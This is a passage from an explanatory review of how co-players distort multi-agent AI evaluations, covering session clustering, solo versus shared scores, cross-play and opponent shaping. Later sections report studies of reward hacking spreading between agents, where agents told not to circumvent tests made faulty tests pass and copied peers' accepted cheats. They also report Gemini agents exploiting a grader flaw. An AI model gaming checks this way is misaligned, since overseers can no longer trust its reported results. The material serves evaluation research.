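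An example shows how this can happen. Suppose two thirds of all agents choose the large server. If every group sends six agents there and three to the small one, every group completes eight jobs. If two thirds of the groups send all nine agents to the large server and the rest send all nine to the small one, the first groups complete six jobs each and the others two, for an average of about 4.7. The GPT agents with a shared number came close to the second pattern. In 17 of 24 groups, all nine chose the large server, and in the other seven, most agents chose the small one.

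The agents acted alike without talking to each other because they were copies of one model responding to the same text. Separate sessions don't prevent this if they all use the same prompt, so an evaluator should also vary the prompts between sessions.

Claude Haiku 5.5, by contrast, chose the large server every time, whatever the numbers, and GPT-6 Luna almost always did. How much crowding wasted also depended on the task. When Ezaki and colleagues left only six jobs to finish, or allowed a second round, sending every agent to the large server wasted nothing.

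### The price of counting sessions

Suppose an evaluator needs 100 independent observations of each version, and each session has eight agents. If the agents were independent, 13 sessions per version would be enough. With r = 0.5, each session counts as only 1.78 independent observations, so the evaluator needs 57 sessions per version.

The Airbnb experiment had a similar loss of precision. Its clustered part had three times as many listings as the other part but almost the same standard error, 0.012 compared with 0.013. Holtz and colleagues call this loss a major barrier to using the method.

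Experiments with very few sessions can't produce a statistically significant result. Zheng and colleagues ran only three sessions per condition on five additional models. Six sessions can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the two-sided p-value from a permutation test can't be lower than 0.10, even if every session in one condition scores higher than every session in the other. With four sessions per condition, the minimum is about 0.03.

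Sometimes there is only one session, as on a live social network, where everyone may affect everyone else and the evaluator has no second network for comparison. The operator can then run a switchback experiment, alternating the whole system between versions. Holtz and colleagues warn that this design works badly if events in one period affect the next, as when a guest looks for a room on Monday and books on Friday.

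*Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) proposes another method for platforms where people and AI accounts mix. It defines the effect as the average outcome for people if every account got the change, minus the average if none did. Neither case occurs, so the method divides the accounts into groups that differ in their exposure to the change and their probability of being human. It then fits a model of how the groups' average outcomes move over time and uses the model to project both cases. The method recovered the true effect on a simulated platform. On a real platform, the accuracy of the estimate would depend on whether the model describes the interactions correctly.

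A more basic objection is that a session score may not show which agent was better. In the small orchard, a team of two As and a team of two Bs both total 60, even though one agent picks faster than the other. The tie is the right answer for the owner of that orchard, but it doesn't help someone choosing a single agent for a larger orchard, or a developer who wants to know whether the new version learned to pick faster. The score is even less informative when the members of a team are all different, because it doesn't show which agents to keep.

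But an evaluator can count by session and still use individual scores. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping the original estimate and recalculating only its uncertainty from independent sessions. The same correction works for difference rewards and for scores earned alongside a background population. For example, if A beats B by an average of 12 apples over ten mixed sessions, the estimate stays at 12, and the error bar is calculated from the spread of the ten session differences. The estimate is still a direct effect, so it predicts which agent will pick more when A and B share an orchard. The evaluator still needs all-A and all-B sessions to measure what an upgrade would gain.

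## Does a solo score predict a score in company?

All-A and all-B sessions take more resources than solo runs because every seat needs an agent. An evaluator could skip them if an agent's solo score predicted its score in a shared session. The five positions imply different answers about whether it does.

Defenders of solo scores expect agents that do better alone to usually do better in company too. Evaluators who use a background population or a field of entrants expect how agents rank to depend on their co-players. Those who measure contributions expect a solo score to overstate an agent's value when its teammates could do the same work, and to understate it when the agents need one another. Those who score whole sessions expect a group's result to depend on how its members work together, which solo runs don't measure.

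A solo score can also predict the order of two agents without predicting the gap between them. In the small orchard, A always picked more apples than B when each had the same co-players, but its lead ranged from 20 apples when each picked alone to about 4 in a crowd.

### One agent for everyone or one agent each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared four ways of using language-model agents when people share a limited resource:

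- **Solo.** One agent works for one person, who owns all the jobs.
- **Coordinator.** One agent works for several people at once.
- **Silent team.** Each person has an agent, and the agents can't send one another messages.
- **Peer-to-peer team.** Each person has an agent, and the agents can send messages.

All the agents in a team are copies of one model. The researchers wrote 77 scenarios in four environments and usually ran each scenario 20 times per arrangement. A benchmark called MAMUBench contains 74 of the scenarios.

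In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight token budget that can't cover all their jobs. The agents have to work out from their users' messages which jobs matter most. For example, one user needs results for an executive review on Monday, while another says Friday would be fine. The score is the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the best possible plan's value.

| Model | Coordinator | Peer-to-peer team | Silent team |
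|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Opus 5 leads in every column, so the score without other agents predicts the order of these two models. It doesn't predict the gap, which shrinks from 32 points to 18 and then 5. The ratio of their scores, however, grows from 2:1 for the coordinators to 3.5:1 for the silent teams. The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because technical errors removed three of the 25 scenarios from the Opus 5 averages.

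The coordinator is alone in its session but has several users. In the true solo runs, a single user owned every job, and peer-to-peer teams of eight and sixteen agents also scored below the agents in those runs. Neither setup tests one team member working alone for its own user. In one four-person scenario, the users' jobs need 72, 54, 72 and 90 million tokens, and the budget is 100 million. Any agent working only for its own user could finish all of that user's jobs, so four separate solo tests could give four perfect scores. The difficulty arises only when all four users want the budget on the same night.

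Larger teams also had a larger share of idle agents. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10%, or from about 2.6 active agents per team to 1.6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. Paliskara and colleagues found that low participation went with low scores, but they used different scenarios for each team size, so size alone may not explain the drop in participation.

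Adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, raised the score at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by value, the team beat the coordinator in scenarios with four or eight users. But this comparison favours the lead, because even its basic instructions were to put the budget "where it does the most good per token", while the coordinator's request ended "Do your best for everyone".

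The results were similar when four agents tried to get code changes approved before a deadline while sharing one or two test machines. Coordinators achieved 92% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 93% with Sonnet 5, and teams achieved 81% with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 scored higher with coordinators and Opus 5 scored higher with teams, but by margins small enough to be chance. Teams reached 97% with both models when they had a lead, everyone knew the order of priority, and the lead began by dropping the least important change, though this was measured in only five runs per scenario.

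### A clinic where the ranking changed

The clinic environment is a better test of whether models rank in the same order alone and in company, because it includes five models. The calendar is full, so an agent can book an urgent patient only by moving a routine appointment. It succeeds if the urgent patient gets a slot in time and the displaced patient gets a new one. A team has one agent for each caller, 17 to 52 in all. The facts that make a case urgent all come in one call in half of the scenarios and are spread over two to five calls in the rest.

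| Model | One call: coordinator | One call: team | Several calls: coordinator | Several calls: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |

When the facts were spread over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first as a coordinator but third as a team, while Opus 5 rose from second as a coordinator to first as a team. When the facts were all in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first and Opus 5 last in both roles, but Qwen fell from second as a coordinator to fourth as a team.

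In both halves, the rank correlation between the coordinators and the teams is 0.7. Two unrelated rankings of five models would agree at least that well about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence that a solo score predicts a score in company. The models' order also changes with how the facts arrive. The two columns of coordinators differ only in that respect, and their rank correlation is only 0.4. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since three of the coordinators are within four points of one another in the one-call scenarios.

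These results are for teams made up entirely of copies of a single model, so they don't show how one GPT-5.6 Sol agent would do in a team of Opus 5 agents.

The drop also depends on how the agents can communicate. In the sessions that both kinds of team completed, Opus 5 agents scored 81.0% without direct messages and 69.5% with them. The agents without direct messages could still read shared patient notes and the calendar, which may explain why the lack of messages was less harmful here than with the token budget.

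With better instructions, the teams outscored their coordinators. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to offer urgent patients only a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Across all 24 scenarios, the Opus 5 team rose from 70.5% to 95.3% and the Sonnet 5 team from 65.3% to 91.8%. Their coordinators, which did not have these rules, scored 84.3% and 74.2%. The teams were clearly capable of the work, but a coordinator with the same rules might still have outscored them.

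In a fourth environment, where personal assistants placed a group order or booked a trip, some of the loss came from the messaging software, which delivered messages to an agent only after it had finished its current turn. Other agents had almost always sent a user's special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the request in view only 47% to 67% of the time. The researchers reran failed sessions and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With this change, 73% of the failed Opus 5 sessions succeeded. When rerun without it, 45.5% succeeded, so nearly half of the failures were partly due to chance.

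### Is splitting the work the problem?

A team might do worse simply because it has to divide one job among several workers. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one alone. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked how much dividing the work hurts performance by giving the same kind of job to pairs of human developers, who solved nine in ten tasks under constraints where pairs of agents solved three in ten.

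Working in pairs caused the developers to fail at most one task in ten, even if they could have solved every task alone. The agents must therefore have had further problems. Khatua and colleagues blame vague or badly timed messages, broken commitments and poor use of the software that merges two people's code.

A good solo score may predict a smaller benefit from teammates. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) compares single agents with teams in 260 configurations, with the same prompts, tools and computing budget for both. An agent that solves 95% of its tasks alone can gain at most 5 points from help but can lose far more through poor coordination. The loss is likely to be greatest when each step depends on the last. Paliskara and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that coordination lowers accuracy on such tasks.

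### Learning from others at equal cost

Co-players can affect an agent's score even when they share no reward and compete for nothing. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) studied language models that each did their own tasks for their own reward. In the social condition, an agent could look at what another agent had just done and how well it had worked. The solo condition had the same number of agents, but they couldn't look at each other's actions or results.

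They measured the benefit of company as

social advantage at cost C = J(social; C) − J(solo; C)

J is the agents' average expected reward by the time the whole population has used C tokens. Social and solo populations have to be compared at the same C because looking at other agents takes tokens, and more tokens usually bring better results. Suppose a social population reaches 70% accuracy after two million tokens, while a solo population reaches 65% after one million and would reach 72% after two million. Company has then lowered accuracy by two percentage points, though comparing 70% with 65% would suggest that it helped.

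The main test was a multi-armed bandit, a game that works like a row of slot machines. For 100 rounds, ten agents chose among 25 machines with different average payouts. Each agent had 4,096 tokens per round for its own choice and any look at another agent, and it earned nothing if it ran out before choosing. The researchers ran each condition eight times per model.

| Model | Social advantage at equal cost | Change in total reward | Change in reward per token |
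|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +1.5% | −30% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 ± 0.34 | +4.0% | −42% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 ± 0.45 | −20.7% | −52% |

None of the differences in the first column is statistically significant after correction for testing three models. The fall in reward per token is significant only for GPT-OSS. So solo rewards predicted social rewards fairly well for two of the models and probably overestimated them for the third.

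A simple program did benefit from company. It scored each machine by its estimated payout, plus a bonus for rarely tried machines, and chose the one with the highest score. A social version used the same rule to decide whether to look at another agent and which one. Over 100 rounds, the social version earned 25.7 ± 2.9 points more than the solo version. Useful information was therefore available, but the language models did not benefit from it.

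The social agents failed even though the choices they copied were usually good. In 93.2% of comparable cases, the machine a GPT-OSS agent copied was better than the best one it had found alone. But the agents soon crowded onto the same few machines and stopped looking for better ones. Qwen's agents also spent too long deciding, and completed a choice in 81% of rounds when they had other agents to look at, compared with 98% when they didn't. Reserving half of the tokens for the choice fixed the unfinished choices and, separately, forcing some independent search fixed the crowding. Neither fix made social agents reliably better than solo agents under the same rule.

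In a second experiment, groups of five agents wrote and revised their own instructions and could copy one another's. At equal cost, these groups scored higher than groups whose agents worked alone by 0.14 percentage points with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 with GLM-5.3-Flash, but neither difference was significant. Timing mattered more. When each GLM agent had to look at others exactly four times, spread over the whole run, the groups finished 3.0 points (±1.1) above the solo groups. Groups whose agents looked all four times near the start, when the others had made few improvements worth copying, finished 2.4 points lower than groups that spread the looks out.

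### A vending business with and without rivals

Vending-Bench, from the testing company Andon Labs, has a solo and a competitive version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, and its score is the average of five runs. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines, so one agent's price cut can take another's customers.

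*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a contest against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 with the highest average balance, $11,182. *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in an earlier contest. Its source was a post by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the developer of GPT-5.5.

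An evaluator can't tell from an Arena win alone whether the presence of rivals changed how two models rank. The evaluator also needs solo and Arena results for the same versions of both models, with enough runs of each. Suppose each model's final balance varies between runs with a standard deviation of $2,000. With five runs per model, two averages have to differ by about $2,900 to be significantly different at the usual 5% level. To show that the ranking had reversed, the evaluator would need one model to lead by at least that much in solo runs and the other to lead by at least that much in the Arena.

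### When all the co-players are copies

Some tests look like solo tests because they involve only one policy, but that policy controls every agent. The first stage of the 2023 Neural MMO competition was one such test. Neural MMO is a role-playing game in which 128 agents search for food and water, fight, trade and improve their skills. Each agent has a task, such as reaching a place or acquiring an item, and an entrant's score is the share of tasks its agents complete.

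*Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, 2025) describes two evaluation stages. In the first, all 128 agents in a session were copies of one entry. In the second, nine entries shared each session with 14 agents each, and an untrained policy controlled the remaining two agents.

| Entry | With 127 copies | In a mixed field |
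|---|---|---|
| Takeru | 17.09% | 25.21% |
| Yao Feng | 16.56% | 24.88% |
| Saidinesh | 10.65% | 12.56% |
| Mori | 8.84% | 10.61% |
| Jimyhzhu | 8.14% | 10.07% |
| Organisers' baseline | 5.98% | 6.39% |

The entries rank in the same order in both columns. Self-play could rank them, though it couldn't rank the agents in the small orchard, presumably because many tasks here don't use up anything that other agents need. But the gaps between scores differed. Takeru's score was 2.9 times the baseline's among copies and 3.9 times in the mixed field, so the organisers' headline claim that the best entry scored four times as high as their baseline depends on the choice of co-players. The two leaders were slightly closer together in the mixed field.

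Choe and colleagues explain that a strong policy does worse among its own copies because strong opponents make tasks harder. If that were the only reason, the weaker finalists should have scored lower in the mixed field, where they met stronger opponents than their own copies, but even the fifth entry's score rose by about a quarter.

The maps may account for some of the rise. The first stage used four maps and the second used 256 new ones. The Takeru team had noticed in training that completion rates differed a lot between maps. The second stage had 1,800 sessions, so its large gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, but because the maps changed, we can't tell how much of the change came from the co-players. The first stage also had no lone agents, so it provides no evidence about solo scores.

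### Partners who never trained together

Agents' ranking by solo score is least likely to hold in company when they need a shared code. Hanabi, a cooperative card game, is the classic example. Players can see everyone's cards except their own and have a limited number of hints to give one another. Two copies of an agent might learn that a hint about red means "play your newest card", but a partner from another training run would misread the hint.

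In 2020, Hu, Lerer and colleagues introduced a training method called Other-Play to discourage such private codes. It randomly relabels things that the rules treat alike, such as the colours of the cards, so that partners can't rely on red having a special meaning. The designer has to know in advance which things are interchangeable.

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models with coding tools to write programs that would play well with unfamiliar partners. Each model had two hours per program and could test its work only with copies of that program. The researchers collected six programs per model, each from a fresh session with a differently worded prompt, and ran 1,024 games for each pairing.

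The clearest reversal was on a layout of Overcooked V2, a newer version of the kitchen game. Agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 154 points with copies of themselves, while programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 138. With partners from other runs of the same method, the self-play agents averaged −55 and the GPT-6 Astra programs 137, so the self-play agents went from leading by 16 points to trailing by 192. The self-play figures come from an earlier study with different numbers of runs and games, but those differences can hardly explain a change of this size.

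Self-play also hid a difference between two of the language models. In another layout, programs by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 averaged 214 and 209 with copies of themselves. With programs from other runs of the same model, they averaged 202 and 120.

The Hanabi results show that passing one cross-play test doesn't guarantee success in another. The table gives average scores with four kinds of partner. The human-like bots learned from records of human games, and the Will-Hanabi bot follows written conventions that human players use.

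| Method | Copies | Other runs of the same method | Human-like bots | Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| The same, with more random play in training | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-Belief Learning (level 4) | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, with the conventions supplied | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
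| Hybrid of learning and GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The first two methods score equally when their agents play with copies of themselves. More random play in training removes almost all of the drop in score when agents are paired with agents from other training runs, but the resulting agents score worst with the human-like bots. Chirra and colleagues therefore treat compatibility between runs as necessary but not sufficient for playing well with strangers.

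Fable 5.1's programs score lower than all three learning methods when paired with copies of themselves, and lower than two of the three when paired with other runs, but far higher than any of them when paired with the Will-Hanabi bot. The bot is an easier partner for programs whose author had read its conventions, but Fable 5.1's other programs also scored 14.9 with it, against about 5 for the best of the three learning methods. The hybrid does well with every partner. It is a neural network that trained by playing with copies of itself while learning to imitate one of GPT-6 Astra's programs, which followed the written conventions.

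How many points an agent loses with unfamiliar partners depends partly on what its developer asks for. When the researchers told language models to write Overcooked programs that scored as high as possible with copies of themselves, the more capable models got higher self-play scores but also lost more points with other partners. A higher self-play score could therefore mean that a model is better at inventing private codes.

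### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

Agents are most likely to keep their solo ranking in a shared session when they differ greatly in skill and sharing only adds competition for the same resources. The ranking can change when sharing a session requires something the solo test left out, such as using a common code or passing on facts. The gaps between their scores are much less stable, and changed even in Neural MMO, where the ranking held.

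To measure these effects properly, an evaluator would run each agent alone and then with the same named co-players, as in Melting Pot's visitor mode. Both sets of runs would use the same maps, tasks, instructions, available facts and token limit for each agent. A third set, in which each agent runs with copies of itself, would separate the effect of having company from the effect of having unfamiliar company.

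When agents share a limited supply, adding co-players must change either the total supply or the amount per agent. In the three-way session in the small orchard, A picked 30 apples. Alone, it would pick 60 with the whole orchard but only 20 with a third of the trees. A's score in company is therefore 30 apples lower or 10 higher than its solo score, depending on which solo run the evaluator uses. The evaluator can avoid this choice by running both.

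The comparison also needs many more agents than most of these experiments had. With five agents, an observed correlation of 0.7 between solo and shared scores is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.5 to nearly 1. With twenty agents, the range narrows to roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

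## Do co-players change an agent's behaviour as well as its reward?

An agent can score lower with co-players than alone because they take some of the reward, because it behaves differently when they are present, or both. An evaluator who wants to infer the agent's own performance from a shared score has to know how much each effect contributes to the difference.

In the small orchard with 60 apples, C changes A's reward but not its behaviour. When A picks beside C, it picks 45 apples in the 15 minutes before the trees are bare. That is 3 apples a minute, the same speed as when A picks alone.

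Suppose instead that A hurries when it sees a rival and picks 4 apples a minute beside C. The trees are then bare after 12 minutes and A has 48 apples. The same division now gives A's speed beside C, not its speed alone. One can split the change in A's score by asking what A would have picked beside C at its solo speed:

48 − 60 = (48 − 45) + (45 − 60)

A loses 15 apples to C's picking and gains 3 by hurrying. The shared session gives the evaluator only A's total of 48, so finding the 45 that A would have collected there without hurrying takes another measurement.

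Some agents have no solo behaviour to measure. A negotiator, for example, cannot negotiate without a partner, and it may concede more to a firm partner than to a generous one. Even if its policy is fixed, that policy may consist entirely of responses to other agents. An evaluator can then report only how the agent behaves with specified co-players, as evaluators who use a background population already do.

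### Rivals that improve together

When co-players learn, an agent's score can stay flat while its play changes a lot. Suppose two programs learn chess by playing each other, and each wins half the games in both the first week and the tenth. They may have learned nothing, or both may have gained 300 Elo points, since the expected result is an even match in either case. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

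Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller, who studied simulated evolution, proposed a remedy in 1995. The researcher saves the best agent from every generation and later tests the current agent against earlier generations of its opponents. If both chess programs have gained 300 points, either should now beat the other's first-week version about 85% of the time.

The results fit in a grid, with one side's generations as rows and the other's as columns. The ordinary training scores are on the diagonal, where both players change from one cell to the next. Along a row, one player stays the same, so the cells are comparable.

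The grid can also reveal agents that keep abandoning and rediscovering similar strategies. A player that moved from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock would beat some saved opponents and lose to others in a repeating pattern. Such cycles have been the most common outcome in competitive experiments with evolving agents.

Even an agent that beats every saved opponent may have a weakness that none of them found. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) looked for such weaknesses by training new opponents. In their game, two predators chase two prey on a grid for up to 200 steps. After 200,000 training sessions, the researchers froze the predators and trained new prey against them for another 100,000. On the smaller grid with unlimited stamina, the new prey survived 10.7 to 47.3 steps longer than the original prey.

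The same experiment shows how a score can mislead when both sides use the learning method under test. Atif and colleagues compared agents that learn separately with teams that learn values for their joint actions. Joint learning generally made predators slower to catch prey and prey easier to catch. When both sides learned jointly, the first effect lengthened the chase and the second shortened it. On the smaller grid, with faster predators and limited stamina, the chase ended 8.3 steps sooner than when both sides learned separately. This was mainly because the prey were worse at escaping, although the shorter chase could be mistaken for better hunting.

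### Steering a learning partner

A focal agent can also influence what its partner learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always cooperates teaches a learning partner to defect, because the partner earns 5 points a round by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. An agent that copies its partner's last move teaches the partner to cooperate, because steady defection then earns only about 1 point a round.

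*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), usually shortened to LOLA, built this kind of foresight into a learning rule. An ordinary learner adjusts the settings of its policy, θ1, to raise its expected return V1(θ1, θ2), and treats the other agent's settings θ2 as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2)

where Δθ2 is the change that the other agent is about to make as it learns. If the other agent takes a step of size η in the direction that most increases its own return V2, then

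Δθ2 = η × (the slope of V2 as θ2 changes)

That slope depends on θ1, so a LOLA agent can choose its behaviour partly for its effect on the partner's next learning update. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes the best-known result, in which LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and so cooperated even though each pursued only its own return.

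LOLA's learning rule assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) describes a game in which two LOLA agents each act on the expectation that the other will adjust, and both end up worse off. *LOQA* (2024) lists later methods that try to fix this and other problems.

Steering complicates evaluation because an agent may score higher by training its partner better, which is a real skill but different from playing well with a given partner. Evaluators can avoid mixing the two by switching off all learning before the test. Atif and colleagues did this when they measured coordination, because continued learning distorts measures of how agents depend on one another. However, their capture times come from the last 10,000 training sessions, when the agents were still learning, although most of the times had levelled off by then. To measure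 steering, an evaluator has to leave the partner's learning on and reset the partner to the same saved version for each focal agent.

A frozen agent keeps what it learned from earlier co-players. Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, let teams of language models revise their own prompts, skills and memories between tasks. In the successful teams, the most capable member took over the lead and outperformed a copy of the same model that had learned alone. The best team scored 25 points higher than a strong model that had learned alone. This was the largest gain among many combinations of members, team rules and learning methods, so a typical team would probably gain less.

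### How cheating spreads

Language models with fixed weights also react to what other agents have written. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether cheating spreads this way. Each model session that submitted work counted as one agent.

The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions forbade circumventing the tests and asked them to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' code from the previous round, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected.

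Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

Teammates do not account for the whole rise from 7% to 94%, because 33% of the team agents had already cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and there was nothing to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence, included only in the team instructions, which stated that the system would label a submission accepted if it passed the visible tests. To check, Vaid gave the sentence to agents working alone and removed it from the team instructions.

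| Instructions | Agents alone | Agents in teams, empty record |
|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 7% | 6% (4 of 68) |
| With the sentence | 44% (30 of 68) | 33% (133 of 408) |

The sentence raised cheating by 37 points among lone agents and by 27 among team agents. Being in a team didn't raise it at all when there was nothing yet to read. The results come from three experiments that didn't all use the same set of problems, so the smaller differences mean little. But an evaluator who compared only the 7% with the 33% would have attributed the effect of the wording to the teammates.

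Teammates' work did matter once there was some to read. The comparison between 94% and 4% probably exaggerates the effect, because an agent saw a cheat only if a teammate had already managed to cheat on that problem. Vaid removed this confound in a later experiment by controlling how many accepted cheats the record contained. When the record went from no cheats to a single accepted one, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. These increases are still very large, and they are much better evidence than that comparison that a co-player's work changed the agents' behaviour.

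Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. GPT-4.1 would have seemed almost as well behaved when no cheats were visible, so an evaluation that didn't show teammates' work would have missed most of the difference between the two models.

Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Agents may therefore copy a recorded cheat partly because it seems permitted and partly because it shows that the test can be passed that way.

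The effect also carried over to new work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Most of the carry-over therefore came from the text of the conversation, which an evaluator can clear between tasks.

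Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. In networks where planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. The comparison involves thousands of agents but only 12 networks, so it is less precise than a comparison of thousands of independent agents would be.

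### A hundred agents and a flawed grader

In Vaid's experiments, a researcher usually planted the first cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case where the agents found one themselves. Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove and a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof. The agents legitimately solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader, and the method spread through the library. Within half an hour, the agents had used it to get credit for the other 34 problems, which nearly doubled the recorded total.

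According to The Next Web, 9% of the agents cheated outright and another 5% did so after first refusing. About a quarter raised the alarm, and the remaining 62% never noticed. The agents that changed their minds are the best evidence that co-players influenced behaviour. One of them reasoned that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff", since others had cheated without consequences. Without a matched solo run, we can't tell how many of the 9% would have cheated anyway.

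Co-players affected an agent's reward here as well as its behaviour. Each problem went to whichever agent submitted first, so an honest agent working on a long proof could lose its chance to score when another agent cheated. Its low score would then be poor evidence of its mathematical ability. The researchers saw the same behaviour in independent runs, so it wasn't a one-off.

### Following peers who are wrong

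Co-players can also change an agent's answers when nobody is cheating. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent make a final decision after reading five peers' answers and reasons. They secretly told some of the peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. The table shows the deciding agent's accuracy on science questions, which have ten options each, and on ambiguous questions, which don't contain enough information for an answer, so the right choice is "unknown".

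| Misleading peers | GPT-4o, science | GPT-4o, ambiguous | o4-mini, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No peers at all | 46.8% | 98.2% | |
| 0 of 5 | 53.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 of 5 | 51.0% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 47.8% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| 3 of 5 | 41.2% | 88.2% | 66.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 29.3% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 19.5% | 23.7% | 27.8% |

On the ambiguous questions, one or two misleading peers had almost no effect, but accuracy fell sharply once they were the majority. The same was true of the reasoning model o4-mini, whose misleading peers were GPT-4o agents. When Ko and colleagues lengthened a single misleading peer's argument from one sentence to three paragraphs, accuracy fell on most tasks.

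The fair baseline is the row with peers but no misleading ones, rather than the row with no peers, because only agents with peers were instructed to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents". The instructions are the same in the lower six rows, so the decline across them comes from what the peers wrote. The size of the decline may still depend on the instructions, because an agent that copies a unanimous group is arguably doing as it was told.

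Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) put less pressure on the agent in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. Four small language models answered a question, read the views of six named people, and then answered again when asked for their "best, most accurate answer". In the control condition, the models answered a second time without reading anything. On questions about common misconceptions, a classifier estimated how strongly each final answer supported a chosen false claim. Average support was 14.2% in the control condition, 9.0% after six correct views and 32.6% after six wrong ones. Wrong views also more than doubled support for the false claim on two other sets of questions.

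Wrong peers therefore hurt agents more than correct peers helped them, even when the agents weren't told to follow their peers. Correct information can also do harm if everyone acts on it, as when the slot-machine players in the previous section crowded onto the same good machines.

### When the judge sees the peers

A co-player can change an agent's score without changing its answer. Many evaluators use a language model as a judge, which may read the whole conversation before it grades the final answer. Guerra and colleagues had six judges rate the same answers twice, once with the peers' views and once without.

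On the questions about misconceptions, the judge Mistral-7B tended to rate an answer higher when shown a conversation with six correct peers and lower when shown one with six wrong peers. Four other judges, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed. Showing the conversation to Mistral-7B would therefore exaggerate the harm done by wrong peers, while showing it to GPT-4o would hide some of it.

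Suppose a judge who hasn't seen the peers' views gives an agent's first answer 4 out of 5 and its revised answer 2. After reading those views, the judge raises the revised answer's score to 3. An evaluator who compares 4 with 3 would record a loss of one point, although the answer became two points worse.

Hiding the conversation solves this problem but doesn't make the judge accurate. Guerra and colleagues had the four open models judge answers known to be correct, and the models gave high ratings to only 73.3% of them. When the models could see the official answer, that rose to 97.5%. An evaluator can check how far to trust a judge by including some answers of known quality.

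### Telling agents that only one can win

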